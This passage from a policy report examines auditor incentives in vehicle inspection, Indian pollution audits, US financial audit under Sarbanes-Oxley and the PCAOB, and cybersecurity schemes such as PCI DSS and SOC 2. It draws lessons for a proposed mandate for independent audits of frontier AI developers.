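Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The pass rate averaged 93%, and each extra competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. This is a small effect, equal to roughly one more pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

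Two comparisons make it less likely that the higher pass rate had an innocent cause, such as better-maintained cars in busy areas. Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more test sites nearby. The effect was also concentrated among cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did.

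Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each area. About half of the areas in their study, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, had only one. They used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to measure what changed when a competitor arrived. The existing company's pass rate on emissions tests rose from 90% to about 95%, so its rejection rate fell by about half. Air pollution rose by about 20% in the areas that gained a competitor. Traffic accidents did not measurably increase, perhaps because drivers learn about faulty brakes even when their cars pass inspection.

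The effect was largest where a monopoly ended. Barahona and his co-authors think this explains the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had many garages to choose from. If they are right, reducing the number of approved AI auditors from ten to five would do little to make them more honest, because Larkspur could still shop around.

They suggest letting companies compete for the right to be an area's only inspector. Chile already awards inspection rights by public tender, and companies offered lower prices in the larger tenders. Another possibility is to assign each driver to one of several inspectors and charge drivers who switch. Both ideas keep some pressure on prices without letting customers choose the most lenient inspector. Legislators who want to reduce auditors' economic rent therefore do not have to let developers choose their auditor.

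### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditor or control the auditor's pay. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor each year. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the plant's pollution.

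Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements, despite rules that looked strict. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for an inaccurate report. Yet plants under the ordinary system reported paying only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

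The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and her co-authors, working with the state regulator, randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants had to accept them.
- **Central pay:** A common fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
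- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. A back-check is a second, independent measurement that tests whether an auditor's report was true.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

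Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were above it.

| Result | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
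| Auditors' overstatement of compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just below" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that some continued. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems showed a similar improvement, so the improvement did not come merely from more honest firms joining the new system.

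### Did honest audits reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system enlarged the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

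The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report would have brought the harshest punishment. An AI mandate might likewise produce honest reports without safer models if developers face no consequences for a bad report.

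Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not clearly reduce that share. The researchers estimated its costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They had only two years of results, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

### Why the parts belong together

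Plants under the new system received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. Without back-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee can keep the extra money and invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor who faces back-checks still has a reason to want to be known as lenient. If auditors are assigned but paid too little to cover the tests, they have a reason to skip them.

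There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. The pollution levels auditors reported under it fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the ordinary system, apparently because they realised a check could happen there too.

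Legislators therefore cannot expect false reports to fall by 80% if they copy only the assignment of auditors, or if they set up a central fund to pay auditors but let developers choose them. SB 813 does less than either measure because its rule on pay leaves q unchanged.

Economic theory also offers a case for having the company pay. *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (Stahl and Strausz, 2010) compares certification bought by sellers with certification bought by buyers and concludes that seller payment is better for society. A seller that volunteers for certification signals confidence in its product, but an audit that the law requires of every developer doesn't send that signal. Larkspur could still send one by choosing an unusually strict auditor. If the mandate assigns auditors, it could preserve this option by letting developers buy additional audits.

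### How far the evidence transfers to AI

Frontier auditors have far fewer possible clients than Gujarat's auditors did. The White House accord covers six companies, and an auditor that works for three of them could lose a third of its income by offending one. Credit-rating agencies also depended on a small number of clients. In an SEC sample, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in securities backed by subprime mortgages, and Bolton and his co-authors expect agencies to favour clients who bring them that much business.

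Random assignment is also easier to undermine in a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only five firms can audit Larkspur, it could hire all five for other work and be on good terms with whichever one is assigned. An assignment rule would also need to restrict those contracts.

The shortage of qualified auditors may make Larkspur hesitate to dismiss a critical auditor, which lowers q, but it may also make a regulator hesitate to disqualify a bad one, which lowers pL. New firms could relieve the shortage, but they may have little to lose. A start-up worth $2 million cannot lose $40 million, so a 5% chance of exposure gives its owners an expected loss of at most $100,000 unless the law makes them personally liable or requires insurance.

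An auditor needs time to understand a developer's systems, so assigning a new one every year could be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as in financial audit. A fixed three-year term with no renewal would remove much of the auditor's fear of dismissal, but it would also allow more time to become friendly with Larkspur's staff.

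Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. If Larkspur decides which evaluators may see its unreleased models, an evaluator could lose access after a critical report even if a central fund pays its fee. The 48-author plan calls for standard terms to prevent developers from shopping for auditors, and says that ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on developers "should also be urgently explored". A mandate could help by guaranteeing evaluators access as well as payment.

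Secrecy makes back-checks harder too. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. A second team at Larkspur would need the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, with the same settings and safeguards, and Larkspur may have changed all of these within days. Larkspur would have to keep a copy and show its secrets to another group of outsiders. Restricting the checkers' access to Larkspur's premises would reduce the risk of a leak, but they must be able to choose their own tests.

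The hardest problem is that the worst harms are rare. Suppose a false report about biological weapons has a 1% chance of being exposed by a real incident. With L still at $40 million, pL is $400,000, far below the $3 million cost of honesty. If nothing else changed, L would have to exceed $300 million for honesty to be more profitable.

Back-checks could close much of the gap. If a second team rechecks 20% of audits and catches half of the false reports among them, the total chance of exposure, p, rises to about 11% and pL to $4.4 million. But if the second team catches only one false report in ten, p is about 3% and lying is profitable again. Back-checks should therefore work better for things a second team can easily recheck, such as access logs or the answers to 500 dangerous questions, than for a claim that the model would never deceive its developers.

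Reputation may protect AI audits more than it protected vehicle inspections. Only a few evaluators are well known, specialists read their reports closely, and a non-profit such as Fieldfare could lose donors and staff if it hid a danger. Duflo and her co-authors agree that auditors in a concentrated market may have better incentives, but point out that concentration alone has not kept American audits and ratings reliable. Arthur Andersen's long-standing reputation did not stop it from approving Enron's false accounts. An auditor can also have two reputations, one among the public for rigour and another among developers for being easy to work with.

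Outsiders could learn which reputation matters more by comparing how often developers keep an auditor after a critical report and after a clean one. In New York, a comparison like this drew on millions of tests. Six or ten developers would provide too few cases for reliable statistics, so a mandate could instead require the developer and the auditor to each explain publicly why the auditor left.

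## Learning from compulsory financial audit

American public companies have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, so researchers have had decades to study what those audits achieve. The evidence is easier to judge if benefits, costs and rents are kept separate. When a rule raises audit fees, the part of the increase that pays for extra work is a cost, and any extra profit for auditors is rent. The benefit is any harm the extra work prevents.

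### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and thought the fees could reach $100 million a year. By December, Enron had admitted to years of overstated profits and had filed for bankruptcy.

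Consulting fees roughly doubled the income Andersen risked by displeasing Enron, which raises F in the honesty condition. Even so, Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to gain from protecting its reputation than from pleasing Enron. But the Houston partners who served Enron had much more of their careers at stake. Anyone judging an AI auditor should therefore ask how much the people signing the report depend on the developer, as well as how much their firm does.

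The SEC had already tried to limit this conflict. In June 2000 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed barring auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, including computer system design. Andersen, Deloitte, KPMG and the AICPA campaigned against the proposal, and members of Congress wrote to the SEC to object. In November the SEC settled for a weaker rule that still allowed most of the systems work but made companies disclose what they paid their auditors. Because of that rule, the public could see what Enron paid Andersen.

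The accounting firms accepted compulsory audit, which supplied their customers, but lobbied to keep selling those customers other services. An AI mandate could lead to similar lobbying years after it passes, over conflict-of-interest rules that few outsiders follow. The firms had an arguable case, because in the theoretical model of *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?*, a general ban on consulting by auditors can either raise or lower the quality of audits.

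Andersen's staff had also destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing. The threat of going out of business, about the largest penalty an auditor can face, had not been enough to prevent the failure at Enron, perhaps because nobody at Andersen thought it likely. Andersen's collapse also left only four large audit firms, which gives regulators a reason to hesitate before endangering another.

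### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The Act moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to a committee of independent directors, and it banned most of the consulting that Levitt had wanted to restrict. It also bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.

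The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit organisation supervised by the SEC. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work, sets standards for them and disciplines those that break the rules, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Most of its money comes from a compulsory annual fee on public companies and brokers, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*, so it does not depend mainly on the audit firms it inspects.

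This levy pays only for the overseer. Sarbanes-Oxley kept the "auditee pays" arrangement, in which companies choose and pay their own auditors, and added something like the back-checks in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards.

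Europe also tightened its rules on auditors, but large failures continued. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, and did not check directly with the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold the money. KPMG, which Wirecard's supervisory board had hired to investigate, reported two months before the collapse that it could not verify much of the company's profit.

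Limits on consulting do not help when an auditor skips a basic check. At Larkspur, the equivalent would be accepting the company's printout of its access logs without looking at the system that produced them.

### Whether inspections improved audits

Nearly every firm that audits American public companies is subject to PCAOB inspection, though the board examines only some of their audits, so it is hard to know how good audits would be without inspections. Some foreign auditors offer a comparison, because their governments refused for years to let the board inspect them. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* notes that the board gained access to firms in China only in 2022.

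Phillip Lamoreaux used this difference in a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Lamoreaux found no such gap before the board had access to either group. Countries that refuse inspectors may be unusual in other ways, but those differences could explain his result only if they started affecting audits at about the time inspections began.

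Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2017 that audit firms also respond to inspectors' criticism. When the board criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on clients' controls, including those of clients whose accounts were wrong. It also charged higher fees. An AI mandate could create a similar incentive by requiring auditors to keep their test records and open them to a public inspector.

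### What the internal-control audit bought

Internal controls are the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having two people approve each large payment. Section 404(a) of Sarbanes-Oxley makes managers assess these controls every year, and section 404(b) makes the outside auditor report on them too. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares have never had to comply with 404(b), because the SEC kept postponing the requirement until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Researchers can therefore compare companies just above and just below the threshold, which should otherwise be much alike.

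Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used this threshold and found that compliance led companies to report their profits more cautiously. It also imposed real costs and, on net, reduced the market value of small companies. The rule was meant to protect shareholders, so this fall in value is evidence that, for shareholders in small companies, its costs exceeded its benefits.

Later evidence on costs supports this. In a study they described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jenny McCallen and three co-authors examined companies with $25 million to $125 million in publicly held shares from 2004 to 2015. They estimated that 404(b) raised audit fees by 50% and overheads by 25%. Regulators had expected the costs to fall with experience. Costs fell in 2009 and 2010, when attention to controls had slackened, but rose again once PCAOB inspectors began to press auditors about controls. The researchers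 found no evidence that the companies' accounts became more reliable.

One measure of reliability is how often companies restate their accounts, meaning they correct published figures. A company restates only after somebody finds an error, so one without an outside check on its controls may seem reliable because nobody has looked for errors. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* uses signs of manipulated earnings and reports that quality got worse among smaller companies but not larger ones.

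*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that the exemption saved exempt companies a total of $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But the exempt companies that wrongly reported that their controls were effective lost $719 million in operating performance because they didn't fix the weaknesses. Investors were also slow to learn of the problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in these companies' market value.

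The $935 million measures how overpriced the shares were for a time, so the sellers gained what the buyers lost. It would therefore be wrong to add the last two figures and conclude that the exemption cost four times what it saved. The $388 million saved on fees also leaves out savings on staff and software, which could be larger if McCallen and her co-authors are right that overheads rose by a quarter.

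Auditors also miss many weaknesses in companies' financial controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of these companies during the period of the errors or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem was public.

Compulsory audit therefore has a certain cost for small companies but an uncertain benefit. The threshold method provides little evidence about very large companies, where errors can hurt many more investors and a fixed cost matters less. Frontier AI developers resemble those large companies in that respect, so evidence from small companies is more useful for deciding whether to extend a mandate to ordinary businesses that use AI.

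### Extra work, rent and higher fees elsewhere

In a sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption from 404(b) between 2019 and 2023, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Some of that increase surely pays for extra work, since the auditor has to test controls that an ordinary audit would not test.

A member of a company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that this raised audit fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. If the fees were all for those hours, the hourly price rose from about $300 to $375, or 25%, while American consumer prices rose by more than a third. On this rough estimate, the hourly price fell after inflation, so the extra hours account for all of the real increase in fees, with no sign of a higher margin.

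Extra hours can still be wasted. The committee member blamed the PCAOB's growing demands, while board officials told GAO that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. A vendor can gain from such demands without raising its hourly rate, because it sells more than twice as many hours.

Rent is easier to see among organizations that Sarbanes-Oxley does not cover. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* (Duguay et al., 2019) studied non-profits and private companies, which share many auditors with public companies. Public companies suddenly needed far more audit work, and the supply of accountants could not grow as fast. Annual fee increases for non-profits more than doubled, and private companies cut their use of accountant-checked reports in bank financing by 12%. The mandate increased the supply of assurance to public companies partly by reducing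 the supply to non-profits and private companies.

The shortage attracted new suppliers. Within five years the concentration of the non-profit audit market had fallen by more than half, and the number of suppliers rose by 26%. This fits the idea that suppliers make less extra profit from scarcity when new firms are free to enter the market. If lawmakers soon require every frontier developer to buy an audit, a hospital that wants its own AI system tested may have to wait or pay more for a few years. Phasing in the requirement would reduce these delays and price increases.

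The market for auditing large public companies did not open up in the same way. According to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Concentration on this scale could let the firms earn rent by charging more than a competitive fee, but measuring that rent would require knowing what the competitive fee would be.

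Oversight may itself discourage competitors. Mark Koziel, the head of the AICPA, said in Accounting Today's *Koziel warns of threats to CPA profession* that some firms had given up public company audits because they found the PCAOB overbearing. Others limited how many public clients they took because a firm with 100 is inspected every year and a smaller one only every three years. Koziel represents the inspected firms, but the threshold does give a firm with 99 public clients a reason to refuse another. An overseer of AI audits could avoid this problem by inspecting a similar share of every auditor's work.

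### What a company reveals by choosing an audit

When audits are compulsory, a company can no longer signal that it is careful by volunteering for one. Suppose half of all AI developers are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones but only 30% of the careless ones would volunteer for an audit. If a developer volunteers, an outsider can raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to 75% before reading the audit report. If it refuses, the estimate falls to 12.5%.

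Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, tested the idea in Britain, where a change in the law freed many private companies from compulsory audit. Lennox reports in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits* that all 5,139 companies in the sample had an audit in 2003, when audits were compulsory. In 2004, once they could choose, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it.

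The companies that kept their audit received better credit ratings, even after allowing for changes in size, performance and the economy. They were audited in both years, so the amount of checking had not changed, but lenders could now see that they wanted it. The ratings of companies that dropped the audit got worse, both because they had lost the check and because they had shown that they did not want it.

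In 2003, when the audit was still compulsory for both groups, the companies that later dropped it paid £4,270 on average and the others paid £5,680. A difference remained after the researchers accounted for company size and other influences on fees. Companies that did not want an audit apparently looked for a cheap one. A mandate can make such companies buy an audit without making them want a thorough one.

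A voluntary audit is not always a good sign to lenders. *Voluntary Audits and the Cost of Debt Capital for Privately Held Firms* (Kim, Simunic and colleagues, 2011), a study of Korea, is one of several that link audits to cheaper borrowing. But *The value of a voluntary audit in debt financing* (Tervo and Jokipii, 2018) found, in 5,254 observations of small companies, that those with a voluntary audit paid slightly higher interest. *Cost of Debt for Private Firms Revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues), which uses a sample of 4,058 companies, offers the explanation that some companies choose an audit because lenders already doubt them, in which case the choice is a sign of risk.

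For AI, a developer's reason for seeking a certificate matters a great deal. Larkspur might volunteer because it is proud of its safety work, or because a large customer has become nervous after an incident. The six companies in the White House accord made their pledge together under political pressure, so the pledge is weak evidence of which of them wanted an audit.

A mandate would damage the signal most if it required the same certificate that careful developers already buy. Legislators could preserve some of the signal by requiring a basic audit and having auditors publish the level of assurance they provided. With Brundage and colleagues' four levels, for example, Larkspur could stand out by passing at the second level when the law required only the first.

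The lost signal is a drawback of a mandate, but not a sufficient reason to reject one. In Britain the ratings concerned the risk to lenders, who could refuse a loan or charge more for it. A hospital has no such choice if a criminal uses Larkspur's model to steal its records. A third of the British companies also stopped their audits as soon as they could, and voluntary certification would miss companies like these.

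### Who oversees the overseer

Inspections work only if firms cannot prepare for them. From 2015 to 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came through a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired and a current one who hoped to work there. KPMG staff then reviewed their work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over cheating by its auditors in training exams. An AI overseer would hold equally valuable secrets, such as the questions for its back-checks, so its staff would need a cooling-off period before joining an auditor or developer.

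The PCAOB publishes a deficiency rate for each firm: the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. Ho and Flook give the recent rates:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
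| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so quickly. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. The calculation doesn't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient, so he also looks at how the reports were produced. Audit firms see a draft of their report and may ask the board to change it. In 2025 all four reports carried the same date, but in 2026 EY's came two months after the first two. The board's new chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked at EY. Kramer suspects that somebody removed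 findings, but he calls this speculation.

Some evidence counts against him. Before the new chairman took office, the board's acting chairman had already announced that early results for 2025 were better, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The combined rate had also been only 12% in 2020, which makes 8% less surprising. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB could settle much of the argument by publishing how many findings it dropped between each draft and final report, but Sarbanes-Oxley makes that process confidential.

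The House of Representatives and the SEC also put pressure on the board. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The chair's salary fell by 52%. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

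In June 2026 the board also proposed to drop several quality-control requirements, including one that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

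Penalties are better evidence than case counts of how enforcement changed after Williams left. Of the $17.6 million the board imposed in 2025, only about $300,000 came after her departure. Cornerstone Research counts 28 completed cases about audits in 2025 before she left and five afterwards, but the board also finished most of its 2024 cases early in the year, and Williams was in charge for all of 2024. It completed ten cases in the second half of 2024 and nine in the second half of 2025.

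It is hard to say whether this amounts to capture by auditors. Koziel said that accountants overwhelmingly opposed the quality-control standard, so the June proposal gives them something they had asked for. But an administration that wanted less regulation could have made the same change without any lobbying. Atkins says the board's mission "remains crucial", CFO Dive reported. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a permanent inspection programme for brokers' auditors. Inspectors had found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. A board that wanted only to please auditors would have little reason to seek such a programme.

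The levy protected the PCAOB from companies that might have withheld their money, but the SEC approves its budget and appoints its members, so the government can still put pressure on it. Government approval would give an AI overseer legitimacy but expose it to the same pressure. Multi-year budgets and fixed terms for its leaders would make sudden changes harder, but also make it harder to remove leaders who had become too close to the auditors.

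### Where the comparison is weakest

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards that companies, regulators and courts accept. If a company hides a debt, as Enron did, an expert can point to the rule it broke. AI auditors have no comparable standard for how often Larkspur's model may give useful help with a biological weapon before they should refuse to sign.

Accounting errors are also common enough to study. GAO cites research that found 18,797 restatements by companies between 1995 and 2020, of which 312 involved fraud. In each case, a company's published figures were wrong, so researchers can check what its auditor had written. Despite this evidence, they disagree about whether section 404(b) is worthwhile for small companies. A law covering ten AI developers, aimed at disasters that may never have happened before, will produce far less evidence, so disputes about its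 value could remain unsettled for decades.

Accounts describe a year that has ended, but Larkspur may change its model the week after the audit. However, auditors can test a model repeatedly under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun a company's year to see what its accountants would have done under pressure. An auditor with access to a saved copy of Larkspur's model can ask it the same 500 questions again, with the safeguards on or off, and a second team can repeat the test.

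## Learning from cybersecurity compliance

Cybersecurity compliance is the closest precedent for an AI assurance mandate. Its assessors have spent more than twenty years checking systems that change after the audit. They also have to allow for attackers who study the defences and look for ways round them, as people who want to misuse Larkspur's model would. Some cybersecurity assessment firms now sell AI assurance too, including Schellman, whose chief executive, Desai, called for rules on assessors under the White House accord.

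| Scheme | Who requires it | Who pays the checker | What the checker examines | Evidence of fewer breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Card companies, through contracts | The business that handles card data | Twelve groups of security requirements | Weak and disputed |
| SOC 2 | Business customers | The supplier | Controls that the supplier chose to meet general criteria | Very little in public |
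| CMMC | The US Defense Department, through contracts | The contractor | 15 requirements for basic data, 110 for more sensitive data | None yet |
| Cyber Essentials | Some British government contracts; otherwise voluntary | The organisation seeking the certificate | Five technical controls | Far fewer insurance claims, partly because careful organisations apply |
| TRUSTe privacy seal | Nobody | The website | Mainly the site's own account of its practices | Sites with the seal did worse |

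### Payment cards and PCI DSS

Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies introduced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. They enforce it through the banks that handle card payments for shops, and a business that ignores it can face penalties or lose the right to accept cards. Large retailers and payment processors usually hire an assessor from an approved list each year, while most small shops fill in a questionnaire. The standard also calls for regular scans and penetration tests.

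In April 2008, Trustwave, an approved assessor, passed Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops. Thieves were already inside Heartland's corporate network. They then reached its payment network and collected data on more than 100 million cards before Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, later called the assessors' audits "of no value whatsoever".

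The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to enter its network and took 40 million card numbers.

The card companies answered that a company can pass an assessment and then let its defences slip. Visa said in 2009 that nobody had yet found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon, which investigates breaches and also sells PCI assessments, said the same in 2015 about ten years of its own cases. Critics replied that the standard could never fail if every breach counted as proof that the victim had not followed it.

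Verizon also found that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. If compliance made no difference to breaches, investigators would find about 71% of breached companies out of compliance anyway. The chance of finding ten breached companies in a row non-compliant would then be about 3%, so a long run of such cases is some evidence that the controls work.

But investigators search harder than assessors do, and they already know where the thieves got in. Card companies could also recover fraud losses from a business that had broken the rules, so they had a financial reason to find violations. In a fairer test, the same assessors would examine breached and unbreached companies without knowing which were which.

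Banks and insurers have sued security assessors over data breaches. Merrick Bank sued Savvis, which had approved the payment processor CardSystems in 2004, a year before a breach exposed up to 40 million accounts. The bank put its losses at about $16 million. In 2014 two banks sued Trustwave over the breach at Target but dropped their claims within days. Trustwave denied that Target had outsourced security to it. In 2018 two insurers sued Trustwave for the $30 million they had paid out over the breach at Heartland.

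A bank in this position usually has no contract with the assessor, and the assessor can reply that it checked only a sample on particular dates. Lawsuits like these therefore don't reliably penalize careless audits. An AI mandate could state whether third parties may sue an auditor and what standard of care the auditor owes them.

### SOC 2 and the allegations against Delve

No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many businesses will not buy software from a supplier without one. Chio, in *SOC 2 Broken, Delve Scandal Shows*, calls it the de facto signal of trust in business software and says buyers tend to relax once they have the report. His company sells to businesses that vet suppliers, so he gains if they decide a SOC 2 report isn't enough.

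The supplier describes its system, lists its controls and states that they meet the AICPA's criteria. The auditor tests that statement and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. For example, if Larkspur says managers review employees' access every quarter, the auditor might pick several reviews and look for proof that they took place.

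The supplier has a lot of freedom over what a SOC 2 report covers. Larkspur could include the system that holds customers' accounts and leave out the servers that hold its model's weights. The report must cover security, but Larkspur can choose whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. The criteria do not require a penetration test. Suppliers normally share the full report only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so a visitor who sees a SOC 2 badge on Larkspur's website cannot tell that the report leaves out the servers that hold the weights.

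Delve, a start-up that investors had valued at $300 million, sold software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved it without proper checks, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). In the original post, *Delve*, DeepDelver also claims that the company hosted public pages listing security measures that its customers had never put in place.

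Delve denied the allegations, saying that it only supplies software and templates, that independent licensed auditors issue the reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. Its chief executive called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed.

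According to WeMoral, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared the same typing error. Templates could explain identical descriptions of common policies, but they less easily explain identical test results, because hundreds of real companies would fail different tests. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver takes the allegations seriously but notes that he has not verified them. How the source obtained the reports does not affect whether they are accurate.

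Delve's defence also points to a weakness that would exist even if every allegation were false. A company that refers customers to auditors can put more pressure on an auditor than any single customer can. Suppose Delve sends one audit firm 200 customers a year, each worth $2,000 in profit. If the firm fails too many of them, it risks losing all the referrals, worth $400,000 a year, rather than the $2,000 from one customer. A rule that covers only payments between an auditor and its client would not address this pressure. AI developers will probably buy similar software to prepare for audits, so auditors should also have to disclose who refers clients to them.

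IANS warns that companies that relied on the certificates may face the liability if the certificates turn out to be false. Buyers of AI systems could face the same liability.

### Defence contractors and CMMC

The US Defense Department requires contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. For years it mostly relied on contractors' own word that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements.

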